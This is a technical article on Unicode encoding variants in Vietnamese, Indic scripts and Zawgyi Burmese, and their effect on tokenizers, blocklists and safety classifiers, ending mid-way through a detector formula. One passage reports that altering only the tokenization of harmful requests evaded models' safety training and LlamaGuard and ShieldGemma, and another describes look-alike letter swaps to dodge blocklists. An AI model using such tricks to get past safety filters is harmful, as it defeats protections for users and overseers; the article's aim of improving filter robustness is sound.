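# Competing encodings and Unicode normalization variants in native scripts, and their effect on AI safety filters

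## How the same word can be stored in different ways

Unicode is the international standard that most software uses to represent written text as numbers. It allows more than one sequence of numbers for many words, and some communities also use older schemes that conflict with it. Two messages can therefore look the same on a screen but be stored as different data, called encoding variants. For example, a Burmese post may use Unicode or an older scheme named Zawgyi, and a Vietnamese or Hindi letter may be stored as one number or several. People seldom notice the difference, but software processes the numbers. This includes the programs that look for banned content on social networks and the language models trained to decline dangerous requests.

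### Code points, bytes and fonts

In Unicode, a character is an abstract unit of writing, such as the letter a, a comma or a Burmese vowel sign. Each character has a number, called its code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits (base sixteen, with A to F for ten to fifteen). The letter a is U+0061. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points, according to the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard on its design.

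A computer saves or sends a code point as bytes, which are units of eight bits. The usual method on the web is UTF-8, which uses one byte for an unaccented English letter, two for a letter in many other alphabets and three for a Hindi or Burmese one. Each code point has exactly one UTF-8 form, so the variants come from the choice of code points rather than from UTF-8.

A font supplies the shapes of the text, called glyphs in the Unicode Standard. Software chooses glyphs for the code points and positions them. One code point can produce several shapes (an Arabic letter changes with its place in the word), and several code points can produce a single shape, so readers can't reliably tell from the text on screen which code points are stored.

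The letter é can be stored in two ways. Unicode has a code point for the whole letter, U+00E9, which takes two bytes in UTF-8. It also has a code point for the accent alone, U+0301, a combining mark that attaches to the character before it. Plain e (U+0065) followed by U+0301 therefore also gives é, in three bytes. A good font draws the two identically, but ordinary comparison treats them as different strings. Gorman and Pinter (2024) point this out in *Don't Touch My Diacritics* for C's standard comparison function and Python's == operator.

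Unicode inherited this duplication from earlier standards. ISO 8859 gave letters such as ä and ö their own numbers, while ISO 5426, a standard for library catalogues, built them from a letter and an accent. Unicode's designers wanted to convert text accurately to and from the standards then in wide use, so they kept common accented letters as single code points and added combining marks for building any others. They also promised never to remove a character, which makes the overlap permanent. The standard does not prefer either spelling of é, and the Unicode Consortium describes the two sequences as equivalent.

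*Normalization in HTML and CSS*, a guide from the web standards body W3C, gives the example of a web page that labels some text with the Hungarian word *világ* and a style sheet that italicizes any text with that label. If the page stores á as one code point and the style sheet stores it as two, the browser finds no match and doesn't apply the italics. The fault is invisible because the word looks the same in both files. A moderation filter that checks posts against a list of banned words, character by character, likewise misses a banned word if the post and the list encode it differently.

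### Three kinds of encoding variant

Variants fall into three kinds, and a repair for one does nothing for the others.

The two forms of é belong to the first kind, canonically equivalent sequences. The standard defines canonical equivalence as a relation between sequences that represent the same abstract character and that, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025), "should always have the same visual appearance and behavior". It also covers the order of marks. A letter q with one dot above and one below is the same text whichever dot is stored first, because the position of one doesn't affect the position of the other.

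Unicode handles this kind of variation through normalization, which converts equivalent sequences to a single form, either composed where Unicode allows it (NFC) or fully decomposed (NFD). After NFC, both versions of é are U+00E9; after NFD, both are U+0065 U+0301. Some characters still take more than one code point under NFC. For example, g with a grave accent has no code point of its own, so it remains two. Two further forms, NFKC and NFKD, also merge more loosely related characters, such as a superscript 2 and an ordinary 2. These differences are usually visible and sometimes carry meaning, so the Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC and NFKD blindly to arbitrary text.

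The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* FAQ describes text outside NFC as rare, which is probably right for the web as a whole but misleading for particular languages. According to W3C, most keyboards for European languages produce NFC, but many for other languages are less likely to. In a 2009 post to a W3C mailing list, Addison Phillips gave the example of Vietnamese, whose input systems may or may not compose the letters, depending on the keyboard layout, operating system, fonts and editing software. Even carefully prepared text can mix encodings. Gorman and Pinter found both encodings of the Hindi word for "flood" in one professionally built corpus, the Hindi Dependency Treebank, and two orders of the same Arabic marks in a pair of Arabic corpora.

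The second kind consists of sequences that look alike but that Unicode does not treat as equivalent. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, the letter आ (U+0906) represents a long *a*. It looks like the short vowel अ (U+0905) with an extra upright stroke, which also exists separately as the vowel sign U+093E. A person or a program can put the two together and get something that looks like आ. The Unicode Consortium's chapter on South Asian scripts lists 17 Devanagari vowel letters of this sort, each with the code point to use and one or more sequences under the heading "Do Not Use". This is only advice, since the standard permits every sequence of code points. NFC and NFD leave both U+0906 and the pair unchanged because the standard does not define them as equivalent.

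Whether such a pair looks alike depends partly on the device. A document hosted by the Unicode Consortium reports that the standard and common text-drawing software have different rules for valid Devanagari sequences, and that fonts and drawing software give inconsistent results. A sequence that passes for आ on one phone may look broken on another. Still, ICANN (2025), the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, lists Devanagari sequences that can confuse "even a careful observer", and allows only one of two names that could be confused this way. A filter cannot reject one spelling from every pair, so it needs a script-specific table that replaces each discouraged sequence with the recommended one.

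Legacy encodings make up the third kind, in which the same code points stand for different characters. Zawgyi, a Burmese font with its own encoding, uses the range that Unicode reserves for the Myanmar script (U+1000 to U+109F) but assigns many of those code points to different letters or parts of letters. The Zawgyi and Unicode versions of a word look the same when each is displayed in its own font, but either version appears garbled in the other's font.

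Normalization cannot fix this because it treats every code point as having its standard meaning. The text has to be converted, which first requires identifying its encoding. Identification is the harder step. The Unicode Consortium's *Myanmar* explains that no detector can always be right, because some strings are valid in both encodings. The same word can also be stored in different ways within Zawgyi, because a vowel may come before or after its consonant and a sign may have several code points.

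People who used Zawgyi did not necessarily choose it. Some manufacturers installed a Zawgyi font on their devices instead of a Unicode one, and most mobile devices do not let the owner change the system fonts.

### A message on its way through a system

Suppose two people ask a chatbot the same question in Vietnamese, one using composed letters and the other using decomposed ones. Their messages pass through several pieces of software, and at each step the two encodings may remain different, become identical or become different again.

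1. **Input.** The keyboard, the operating system and the app settle the code points, and this is where the variants begin. Later handling can add more. The file manager on Apple's Mac computers still decomposes file names, according to the Unicode Consortium. Joining two pieces of normalized text can also produce a result that is no longer normalized, for instance when one piece ends in *a* and the next begins with a combining circumflex.

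2. **Normalizer.** This first step rewrites the text into one form. If it applies NFC or NFD, the two Vietnamese questions become identical here and remain so. Two Burmese versions of a question, one in Zawgyi and one in standard Unicode, would pass through still different. Many systems have no such step. In the widely used software library of the company Hugging Face, the normalizer is an optional part, as Hugging Face's *Components* notes. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, compared 14 tokenizers from well-known language models. Ten applied no Unicode normalization, among them those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. Qwen 3 and Aya used NFC.

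3. **Tokenizer.** A language model does not take in letters directly. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or single bytes, and replaces each with an ID number from a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* sets out the order: normalize, split into rough words, cut those into tokens, then add any special markers. Without normalization the vocabulary itself can end up with two tokens that both print as é, as Altıntaş and colleagues observe. A word in decomposed letters may also break into more and smaller pieces than its composed twin.

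4. **Language model.** The model looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each token ID and computes its answer from those vectors. Different IDs mean different vectors at the start. Nothing in the code points tells the model that the two questions are one; it can only have picked that up from training text in which both forms occurred in similar surroundings. The same holds for a refusal, a model's trained response of declining a harmful request.

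5. **Safety classifier.** This is a model that labels text as harmful or acceptable. It may check a chatbot's prompts before the main model receives them and the answers afterwards, or it may stand alone and moderate posts on a social network. A classifier can have its own normalizer and tokenizer, so two messages that the main model receives as one may reach the classifier as two, or the other way round.

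Where text is normalized therefore matters too, because normalization inside the chatbot's tokenizer does not protect a separate classifier that reads the raw message.

### The safety question

Developers train safety classifiers on examples that people have labelled, and train refusals on sample requests. If nearly all of that material is in one encoding variant, the trained behaviour may not carry over to another. A classifier that catches a threat in standard Unicode Burmese may miss it in Zawgyi, or may penalise a harmless post because the tokens are unfamiliar.

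The way text is split into tokens can affect safety measures even when every code point stays the same. Altıntaş and colleagues cite work by Geh and colleagues (2025), who changed only how harmful requests were tokenized. That was enough to evade models' safety training and two safety classifiers, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma. But an attacker can search for the split that works best, whereas a person typing Vietnamese gets whichever split results from the keyboard's encoding, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary variants cause trouble.

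Encoding variants are unintentional, unlike the better-known problem of words disguised with look-alike letters from other scripts. Latin *o*, Cyrillic *o* and Greek omicron are nearly indistinguishable in most fonts, so a spammer can swap one for another to keep a word from matching a blocklist. Unicode deliberately encodes them as separate letters because they belong to different scripts, and normalization does not merge them. *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026) describes the lists of confusable characters that Unicode publishes to help programs find them. A filter can reasonably treat a word that mixes scripts as suspicious, but treating encoding variants the same way would cast suspicion on people for typing their own language on their own devices.

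Romanization, or writing a language in Latin letters, is a separate issue. Examples include Pinyin for Chinese and the "Finglish" that some Farsi speakers use. Filters may handle it badly too, but readers can see that the text is different. The same is true of ordinary spelling variation. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) gives the example of one word that appears as both *amdara* and *andara* and so takes up two places in a tokenizer's vocabulary, a common result of unstandardised typing in Indian languages. Altıntaş and colleagues also separate look-alike characters from romanization in their test, which covers English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, but not Burmese, Vietnamese or Hindi.

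## Composed and decomposed letters in Vietnamese and Indic scripts

Vietnamese is close to the best case for Unicode normalization. A letter with two accents can have five encodings, and normalization reduces them to one. Normalization works less well for Indic scripts. NFC, which is meant to produce composed letters, splits some Hindi letters into two code points, and several common look-alike sequences in Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Burmese stay different in every normalization form.

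### Normalization step by step

The letter ệ in *Việt* is an e with a circumflex above it and a dot below. The circumflex changes the vowel sound and the dot marks the tone. Unicode has one code point for the whole letter, others for e with just one of the marks, and others again for the marks alone. That allows five sequences, all canonically equivalent:

| Stored sequence | Parts | Bytes in UTF-8 |
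|---|---|---|
| U+1EC7 | ệ | 3 |
| U+00EA U+0323 | ê, dot below | 4 |
| U+1EB9 U+0302 | ẹ, circumflex | 5 |
| U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 | e, dot below, circumflex | 5 |
| U+0065 U+0302 U+0323 | e, circumflex, dot below | 5 |

The Unicode Consortium's algorithm takes two steps to reach NFD and a third to reach NFC.

1. The program replaces every composed character with its parts, using a table in the Unicode data, and repeats this until nothing more comes apart. U+1EC7 needs two rounds. It first becomes ẹ and a circumflex, and then the ẹ becomes e and a dot.
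2. The program sorts the combining marks. Every code point has a number called its combining class. Letters have class zero and never move. Neighbouring marks with other classes go in order from the lowest number to the highest. In a file of test data for normalization software, Scherer (2010) lists the dot below under class 220 and the circumflex under 230, so the dot comes first whichever mark the writer typed first. The text is now in NFD.
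3. For NFC, the program goes back to the front of the string and looks for pairs that have a composed character. It joins e and the dot into ẹ, then ẹ and the circumflex into ệ.

All five sequences therefore end as U+0065 U+0323 U+0302 in NFD and as U+1EC7 in NFC.

The combining class roughly reflects where a mark sits. A dot below and a circumflex above, as in ệ, can be stored in either order, like the two dots on the q in the previous section. Order matters when two marks are in the same place, because the first one stored sits closer to the letter. The letter ế, in *tiếng* ("language"), has a circumflex and an acute accent, both above the e and both in class 230. The sort leaves them in their original order, so an e with the acute first is a different text. As a result, ế has three equivalent sequences, while ệ has five. *Tiếng Việt*, the Vietnamese name of the language, contains both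 letters and so has fifteen encodings.

Putting the tone mark first does no harm, though it may look wrong to Vietnamese readers, who think of ệ as the letter ê with a tone mark. In answer to a similar complaint about Arabic, the Unicode Consortium explains that it guarantees only that equivalent strings always end up with their marks in the same order, not that the order is linguistically correct.

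NFKD and NFKC follow the same steps as NFD and NFC but use a larger table for the first step, decomposition. For example, they also split the single character ﬃ into three letters and turn the one-character Roman numeral Ⅳ into I and V. For the Vietnamese letters here, NFKC gives the same result as NFC. The Unicode Consortium prefers NFKC for identifiers, especially where security is a concern, and NFC for general text. NFKD and NFKC can also make text much longer. The Arabic code point U+FDFA, which stands for a religious phrase, expands into 18 code points.

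Many developers never encounter normalization problems. Unaccented English text is the same in all four normalization forms, and NFC leaves Latin-1 characters unchanged, which include the composed letters of most Western European languages. A program without a normalizer can therefore pass every test in English, French and German and still fail in Vietnamese.

### Where the Vietnamese forms come from

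The variety goes back to the one-byte encodings that computers used before Unicode. These had 256 values, and ASCII already took half of them for English letters, digits, punctuation and control codes. Vietnamese has 12 vowel letters, six tones (one of them unmarked) and two cases, which makes 144 combinations, as a reader points out in a comment quoted in Kaplan (2010), *On my "Vietnamese Plus" and "pseudo-Form V" constructs*. Twelve of those are plain ASCII letters. The other 132, plus đ and its capital, make 134 characters, six more than the 128 places ASCII left free.

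Encoding designers dealt with the shortage in different ways. VISCII gave every letter its own number by replacing six control codes. TCVN3 left out the capitals with tone marks, and people who needed them switched to a font with only capitals. Microsoft's code page 1258 kept ă, â, ê, ô, ơ, ư and đ as whole letters and made the five tone marks combining characters. This follows the Vietnamese alphabet, which counts ê as a separate letter but treats tone marks as additions to letters.

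Converting VISCII text to Unicode one character at a time gives the fully composed ệ (U+1EC7), while converting text from code page 1258 the same way gives the half-composed U+00EA U+0323, which is neither NFC nor NFD. Kaplan, who worked at Microsoft, called this form "pseudo-Form V" in a post answering a developer who had tried to convert ễ from Unicode to code page 1258 with the standard Windows function. The conversion failed, even though the code page can represent the letter as ê plus a tilde. Normalizing first would not have helped, because NFC produces a single code point that the code page lacks, and NFD separates the circumflex, which the code page has only as part of whole letters. According to Kaplan, no Windows function could do the conversion.

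Few programs still used code page 1258 directly by then, but it still influenced the Windows keyboard. Kaplan (2012), in *What's the difference between Tiếng Việt, Tiếng Việt, and Tiếng Việt?*, blames Microsoft's Vietnamese layout for producing the half-composed form in new Unicode text. A layout that produced NFC would have needed many more key combinations, and it was already too late to add one to Windows 8. The post began with a colleague who had read the phrase on her phone and asked why the ế looked wrong when the ệ looked fine. Readers do sometimes notice the half-composed form when a font handles combining marks badly.

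It is hard to say how much Vietnamese text is half-composed. A reader commented on the same blog post that most Vietnamese people use an input program such as UniKey instead of the Windows layout. With one common typing method, they press e, e and s to get ế, and the program can replace the letters already on the screen with a single composed character. If the reader is right, the half-composed form is probably in the minority, but one blog comment is weak evidence.

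Microsoft seldom uses the fully decomposed form, NFD, according to Kaplan, but Apple's old file system, HFS+, stored file names in a variant of it. Its successor, APFS, no longer enforces this, but the Mac's file manager still decomposes names, as the previous section noted. A Vietnamese document can therefore have its file name in NFD and its text in NFC, and a search for a word that appears in both may find only one.

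### Hindi letters that NFC takes apart

Hindi extends its alphabet with a dot called a nukta, placed under a consonant. The letter ड is a kind of d, and with the dot it becomes ड़, a flapped sound closer to r, as in साड़ी ("sari"). Unicode has a single code point for the dotted letter, U+095C, which takes three bytes in UTF-8. The plain letter followed by the dot, U+0921 U+093C, takes six. The two encodings are canonically equivalent, like the two forms of é, but NFC converts U+095C to the two-code-point sequence, whereas it composes é into one code point.

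NFC produces the two-part form because the third step of its algorithm, which recombines characters, must skip a list of exceptions called the composition exclusions. According to the Unicode Consortium, a character on this list cannot occur in any of the four normalization forms. The list, which Postgres Pro (2017) copied into a patch for the PostgreSQL database, includes all eight Devanagari letters from U+0958 to U+095F and the Bengali letter U+09DC. A table in *Devanagari, Hindi*, Ishida's (2026) guide to encoding the script, also shows that U+095C becomes U+0921 U+093C under both NFC and NFD.

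In *Døñ’t Tòůčḥ Mý Dïąçŗıtīcs*, the conference version of the paper cited earlier, Gorman and Pinter (2025) incorrectly describe NFKC as composing the dot with its letter. NFKC uses the same recomposition step and exclusions as NFC. The error doesn't affect their argument, because a program that learns from text needs every copy of a word in the same form, and NFKC provides that even though it leaves the letter and dot as separate characters.

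The Unicode Consortium explains that some composed letters are excluded from NFC because one aim of NFC was to match older encodings, which stored those letters as separate parts. This group contains the Hindi letters and some Tibetan and Hebrew characters, and it has not changed since 2001. Other exclusions protect existing text. If a future version of Unicode added a single code point for Q with a caron (ˇ) and NFC used it, every older document with Q and a separate caron would stop being in NFC. The standard therefore bars such new code points from NFC, so a word list normalized today stays normalized in later versions. A third group consists of duplicates such as the ohm sign, which normalization replaces with the Greek capital omega.

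Suppose a moderator's keyboard produces U+095C, and the moderator adds a Hindi slur containing that letter to a blocklist. If the filter applies NFC to incoming posts but not to the list, the entry can never match. Even a post with the same code points gets through, because NFC splits the letter in the post before the comparison. Normalizing the list as well fixes the problem.

Ishida lists three dotted letters, ऩ, ऱ and ऴ, that NFC does compose into single code points. Unicode recommends the single form for these three and the two-part form for the eight excluded letters. Another dotted letter, झ़, has no single code point. Hindi text in NFC can therefore contain some dotted letters stored as two code points and others as one. Ishida finds it hard to imagine writers knowing these rules, let alone following them, and expects that Devanagari text will always contain a mixture of the two forms.

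Vowel signs in neighbouring scripts behave more like é. The Bengali sign for *o* has one piece on the left of its consonant and one on the right. The whole sign has its own code point, U+09CB, and so do the two pieces, U+09C7 and U+09BE. NFC joins the pieces into U+09CB. It does the same for the Tamil sign for short *o*, which is either U+0BCA or the pair U+0BC6 U+0BBE. The Devanagari sign for *o*, U+094B, also looks like two pieces, an upright stroke (U+093E) with a slanting mark on top (U+0947). But Unicode doesn't define the pair as equivalent to the single sign, so normalization leaves the pair unchanged, and Ishida warns against using it for this reason. Filter code that has been tested on Bengali therefore may not work for Hindi.

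### Look-alikes that stay different

The pairs in this table can look the same on a screen, but none of the four normalization forms makes them equal.

| Text | Usual sequence | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi ई (long *i*) | U+0908 | U+0930 U+094D U+0907 |
| Hindi ख (*kha*) | U+0916 | U+0916 U+094D U+093E |
| Malayalam ൻ (final *n*) | U+0D7B | U+0D28 U+0D4D U+200D |
| Bengali ৎ (final *t*) | U+09CE | U+09A4 U+09CD U+200D |
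| Burmese ို (vowel *o*) | U+102D U+102F | U+102F U+102D |
| Vietnamese Đ | U+0110 | U+00D0 |

The first row is the same kind of case as the Hindi vowel आ from the previous section. A Unicode Consortium document of feedback on Indian languages reports that many users see such letters as a base plus a vowel sign and enter them as two pieces. It also gives examples of users typing a vowel sign twice or putting signs in the wrong order. It recommends accepting only the single code point as valid, which may help keyboard makers but does not fix existing text.

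Consonants have the same problem. Most Devanagari consonants end in an upright stroke, which they lose when another consonant follows directly. A writer produces this half-form by adding the virama (U+094D), which cancels the consonant's built-in vowel. The vowel sign U+093E looks like the missing stroke, so a half-form followed by that sign can pass for the whole letter. The Unicode Consortium's chapter on South Asian scripts lists 33 consonants with sequences of this kind to avoid. It also gives a few two-consonant clusters with the same problem and notes that there are many more. A fixed list of replacements could not cover them all, so a repair has to work by rule. A Bureau of Indian Standards document on Hindi takes this approach, using composition rules to tell valid syllables from invalid ones.

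The Malayalam and Bengali pairs come from changes in Unicode itself. Malayalam has special forms, called chillu letters, for consonants with no vowel after them. Writers at first had to encode each one as a consonant, a virama and the zero width joiner (U+200D), an invisible character used to request a joined shape. Unicode 5.1 gave the chillus their own code points in 2008, and Unicode 4.1 had done the same in 2005 for khanda ta, the Bengali *t* without a vowel. The standard did not declare the old and new encodings equivalent in either case. Older documents still contain the three-character sequences, as does new text from software that was never updated.

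Invisible joiners can also make text that looks the same differ in encoding. In Devanagari, a zero width non-joiner (U+200C) after the virama keeps two consonants from merging and makes the virama visible. If a font has no merged shape for those consonants, it may show a visible virama anyway, and the text then looks the same with or without the non-joiner. In a font that has the merged shape, the two look different. Normalization rightly keeps the joiners, since they can affect how a word looks. Deleting them is unsafe because an old-style chillu without its joiner is just a consonant with a virama. Gorman and Pinter mention that the zero width joiner and non-joiner are both missing from the vocabulary of mT5, a multilingual language model, and suspect that a cleaning program removed too much.

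The Burmese pair resembles the Vietnamese ệ, with one mark above the letter and one below, and no visible reason to prefer either order. The algorithm sorts the Vietnamese marks because they have classes 220 and 230, but it leaves the Burmese vowel signs in their original order because both have class zero, like ordinary letters. Software that accepts both orders displays them identically, but the stored text differs. The Unicode Consortium can't correct this because it has promised that normalization will always give the same result for existing characters.

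Vietnamese also has a look-alike problem, because the capital Đ and the Icelandic capital Ð have separate Unicode code points but look the same in most fonts. Underthesea's *Text Normalization*, the documentation for a Vietnamese language toolkit, lists this mix-up among the common faults that the software repairs. Many filters convert text to lower case before comparing it, which makes the problem worse because the Vietnamese letter becomes đ and the Icelandic one becomes ð, which no longer look alike.

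Some words have two correct, visibly different spellings that Unicode normalization doesn't merge. Vietnamese writers put the tone mark in the word for "transform" on either vowel, as *hoá* or *hóa*. In NFD, the first is h, o, a, accent and the second is h, o, accent, a. Normalization can swap marks only with other marks, so no normalization form moves the accent past the *a* and makes the two spellings match. Underthesea changes *hoá* to *hóa* with a separate rule before it applies NFC. Hindi has similar pairs. The language's name is ordinarily spelled either हिंदी, with a dot for the *n*, or हिन्दी, with the letter itself. A blocklist needs both spellings of such words, or a rule written for the language.

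### Mixed forms in published corpora

Gorman and Pinter found the two encodings of "flood" (बाढ़) in the Hindi Dependency Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked up. Researchers used the treebank in a 2017 competition for parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. The word's last letter is U+095D in one form and U+0922 U+093C in the other. A parser trained on the raw text had to learn the two forms as separate words, and normalizing the treebank made the parser slightly more accurate. Gorman and Pinter reported the inconsistency, and the maintainers have since marked it as fixed.

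Their Arabic example is the word عِدَّة ("number"), which two corpora encode differently. Its letter د carries two marks, a short *a* (U+064E) and a shadda (U+0651), which doubles the consonant. The Prague Arabic Dependency Treebank puts the vowel first, which is Unicode's order, while the Arabic Broadcast News Transcripts put the shadda first. Both marks sit above the letter, like the two accents on ế, but Unicode gives them different classes, so any of the four normalization forms puts the vowel first in both corpora.

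These two examples show that mixed forms can arise within a single corpus, as in the Hindi case, or only when someone combines two collections, as in the Arabic case. They don't show how common mixed forms are. The second problem is hard to spot by checking each source for consistency, and large language models are trained on text from far more than two sources.

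## Zawgyi and standard Unicode Burmese

Zawgyi is a free Burmese font from 2006 that most people in Myanmar used online for about a decade. Because it gives Unicode's code points other meanings, software has to guess which encoding a text is in before converting it. The guess is reliable for a paragraph of Burmese but less reliable for a two-word comment, a post that mixes both encodings, or a text in Shan, Mon or Karen, which are other languages of Myanmar that use the Burmese script.

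### How a free font came to dominate

Burmese is hard to display because its signs change shape to fit the letters around them. When an *r* follows another consonant, for example, writers draw it as a line around that consonant. The line has to be wider for a wide letter and shorter where another sign needs the space. Unicode has one code point for this sign and leaves its shape to the font and the text-rendering software, but in the early 2000s Windows could not yet shape Burmese text. Ngwe Tun, who made an early font called Myazedi, worked around this by giving each shape its own code point, as Hotchkiss recounts in *Battle of the fonts*. Typists then had to pick the right shape themselves, and the *r* sign alone had eight.

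Myazedi cost $100 for a user and $1,000 for a developer or publisher, far more than most companies in Myanmar could pay. Zawgyi-One was released free in Mandalay in 2006. It closely resembled Myazedi, and its first version still contained some of Ngwe Tun's copyright messages. His company threatened to sue. Zawgyi's makers then altered the font to make copying harder to prove, which also took it further from Unicode.

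Unicode had included the Myanmar script since 1999, but the early design was awkward. In Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode*, Ye Myat Thu, a developer of Zawgyi, says the Unicode version of the time could not support medials, the signs for *y*, *r*, *w* and *h* after a consonant. Hosken's *Representing Myanmar in Unicode*, a technical note on the script, gives this some support. It describes how version 5.1, released in 2008, two years after Zawgyi appeared, added characters and greatly simplified the way Burmese text is built up. Hosken adds that a change of this size is nearly impossible once an encoding is in wide use, and that Unicode Burmese was not. Zawgyi was, and the medials are among the characters on which the two systems now conflict.

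Demand for Burmese text online rose with the monk-led protests of 2007 and Cyclone Nargis in 2008. A popular news portal used Zawgyi and linked to the download, and a well-known blogger published instructions for blogging with it. Unicode fonts existed by then, but getting one to work on Windows took some technical knowledge. Later Zawgyi releases were easier to install but harder to stop using. Hotchkiss reports that some put Zawgyi's letters into Arial, the standard Windows font, while others came as a browser plug-in that couldn't be uninstalled.

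Zawgyi then spread to nearly everyone else through mobile phones. SIM card prices fell sharply after the political opening of 2010, and phone ownership rose rapidly from around 2013. According to Global Voices' *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate from Zawgyi* (2019), Android phones of that period had a Unicode font for reading Burmese but no keyboard for writing it. Phone shops therefore installed a Zawgyi font and keyboard, and some Chinese manufacturers made Zawgyi the main font on phones for the Myanmar market. Huawei and Samsung, the two most popular brands, came to support it out of the box.

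After that, few people had a reason to change. Someone who switched to Unicode could no longer read friends' messages, and a news site that switched risked losing readers. Burmese Wikipedia, which used Unicode, was unreadable on most of the country's phones. A conference speaker who grew up in those years remembers, in ATypI's *Scripts in Transition* (2026), whole social media feeds appearing as blank boxes on a device without the right software. By August 2018, more than 90% of phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, according to Facebook's *Update on Myanmar* (2018).

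### Visual order and extra shapes

Standard Unicode Burmese stores characters in the order they are pronounced. The vowel *e* is written to the left of its consonant but pronounced after it, so Unicode puts its code point after the consonant. The *r* sign also comes after the consonant, although its stroke begins on the left. Zawgyi puts both before the consonant, in the order people write them on paper. Many people found this easier to learn, but a plain alphabetical sort then files many words under their vowel, and the characters are in the wrong order for a search program written for Unicode.

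The main Myanmar range has 160 code points, and Burmese needs about 80 of them in standard Unicode. *Fixing Burmese* (Carr, Hoffman and Swartz, 2018), a set of slides on how Google dealt with the problem in its search engine, reports that Zawgyi needs all 160, because it gives each shape its own code point. Unicode had set aside the other 80 or so mainly for minority languages. Zawgyi uses U+107E to U+1084 for seven of its eight *r* shapes, but Unicode assigns them to Shan letters and signs. U+1062 is a vowel in Sgaw Karen, but in Zawgyi it is a small *g* written under another consonant. *Zawgyi and Unicode in Myanmar* (Aung Kham, 2014) also lists Mon, Kayah and Rumai Palaung among the languages whose code points Zawgyi reuses.

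A phone with only a Zawgyi font shows standard Shan or Karen text as fragments of Burmese. Carr and colleagues put the number of Shan people at 3.2 million, Karen at 2.6 million and Mon at 750,000. Some Shan, Mon and Pa-O users responded by making Zawgyi-style keyboards for their own languages, which let them write to each other but added incompatible encodings. In *Why we should stop Zawgyi in its tracks*, a talk in Yangon, Watkins (2016) argued that Zawgyi harms people who don't use it as well as those who do.

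The spare shapes also give Burmese words several spellings within Zawgyi. Hotchkiss gives the example of *myo*, which has five parts: the letter *m*, the *r* sign (pronounced *y* here), two vowel signs and a dot for the tone. The dot has three code points in Zawgyi and the *r* sign has eight. Six combinations look right, and many more look odd but readable. A blocklist in Zawgyi would need an entry for each combination.

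Unicode is meant to give each word exactly one encoding, and Hotchkiss says it does, but in practice some words can be encoded in more than one way. For example, normalization leaves the two vowel signs in *myo* (U+102D and U+102F, the pair from the previous section) in whatever order the writer stored them. Hosken's note recommends putting the consonant first, then medials, vowels and tones. Good keyboards follow this order, but the note is only advice. Even so, Unicode has far fewer stray spellings than Zawgyi.

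### The name of Myanmar in both encodings

Carr and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a search for the country's name, *Myanmar naing-ngan*, or မြန်မာနိုင်ငံ. Their two queries look the same when each is in its own font, but contain these code points:

- **Zawgyi:** U+103B 1019 1014 1039 1019 102C 108F 102D 102F 1004 1039 1004 1036
- **Unicode:** U+1019 103C 1014 103A 1019 102C 1014 102D 102F 1004 103A 1004 1036

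Both have 13 code points and take 39 bytes in UTF-8. They differ at five positions: the first, second, fourth, seventh and eleventh.

The first syllable, *myan*, consists of *m*, the *r* sign and *n*. In the first two positions, Unicode has the *m* (U+1019) and then the *r* sign (U+103C). Zawgyi puts the *r* sign first, because the sign is drawn starting to the left of the *m*, and uses a different code point for it (U+103B).

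Burmese consonants have a built-in vowel. A small mark above the consonant, called an asat, removes that vowel from the *n* at the end of *myan* and the *ng* at the end of *naing*. Asat is U+103A in Unicode and U+1039 in Zawgyi, so the fourth and eleventh positions differ. The seventh position differs because the *n* at the start of *naing* has a vowel sign underneath. Zawgyi makes room for the sign by using a special *n* with a shortened leg (U+108F). Unicode uses the same *n* as in *myan* (U+1014), and the font shortens the leg.

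Every code point in the Zawgyi version also has a meaning in Unicode, and often it is a completely different one:

| Code point | Meaning in Zawgyi | Meaning in Unicode |
|---|---|---|
| U+103B | *r* after a consonant | *y* after a consonant |
| U+103C | *w* after a consonant | *r* after a consonant |
| U+1039 | asat | puts the next consonant underneath |
| U+103A | *y* after a consonant | asat |
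| U+108F | *n* with a short leg | tone mark in Rumai Palaung |

The Zawgyi version, interpreted as standard Unicode, starts with a *y* sign that has no consonant to attach to. An *m* is then placed beneath the *n*, a Palaung tone mark replaces the *n* of *naing*, and one *ng* is placed beneath another. A Unicode phone displays something like this jumble, and a filter or language model built for standard Burmese receives the same jumble as input.

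NFC doesn't make the two versions match, because both are already in NFC and normalization leaves them unchanged. None of these code points decomposes, no neighbouring marks need reordering, and no pair has a composed form. NFC does change some Burmese text, since it moves the tone dot (U+1037) in front of a U+1039 or U+103A that directly precedes it. It makes the same change in Zawgyi text, even though U+1039 has a different meaning there than in Unicode.

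Unicode could not solve the problem by declaring the Zawgyi and standard sequences equivalent. If U+103B and U+103C were treated as equivalent, for instance, standard Burmese words that differ only in having a *y* or an *r* after the consonant would become identical. A program must therefore identify the encoding before it can interpret U+103B.

### Guessing the encoding

Nothing in the bytes identifies text as Zawgyi or standard Unicode. A web page can be labeled UTF-8 and contain Zawgyi without any program reporting an error, although the Unicode Consortium says the label does not technically apply to Zawgyi. Carr and colleagues considered adding invisible characters to messages to mark their encoding, but in 2018 they had no clear solution.

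The early detectors relied on handwritten rules. Google Search used one that treated any code point outside the Burmese part of the range as a sign of Zawgyi. Mon and Shan letters are outside that part, so Google Search mangled pages in those languages by converting them as if they were Zawgyi.

Carr and colleagues then tried three kinds of statistical model that learn from samples of text in each encoding. A Markov chain uses the probability that one code point follows another, a 2-gram model uses the likelihood of each pair of neighbouring code points, and an LSTM is a neural network that reads text in sequence. They chose the Markov chain, which became the detector in Google's *Myanmar Tools* (2017), a free software library that also converts text.

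The detector goes through a string one transition at a time, including the transition from the start of the string to its first character and from its last character to the end. For each one it compares two probabilities, one learned from Unicode text and one from Zawgyi text. If *b* is the code point that follows *a*, the calculation is:

`S = sum of [ log P_unicode(b after a) − log P_zawgyi(b after a) ]`

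`Probability of Zawgyi = 1 / (1 + e^S)`

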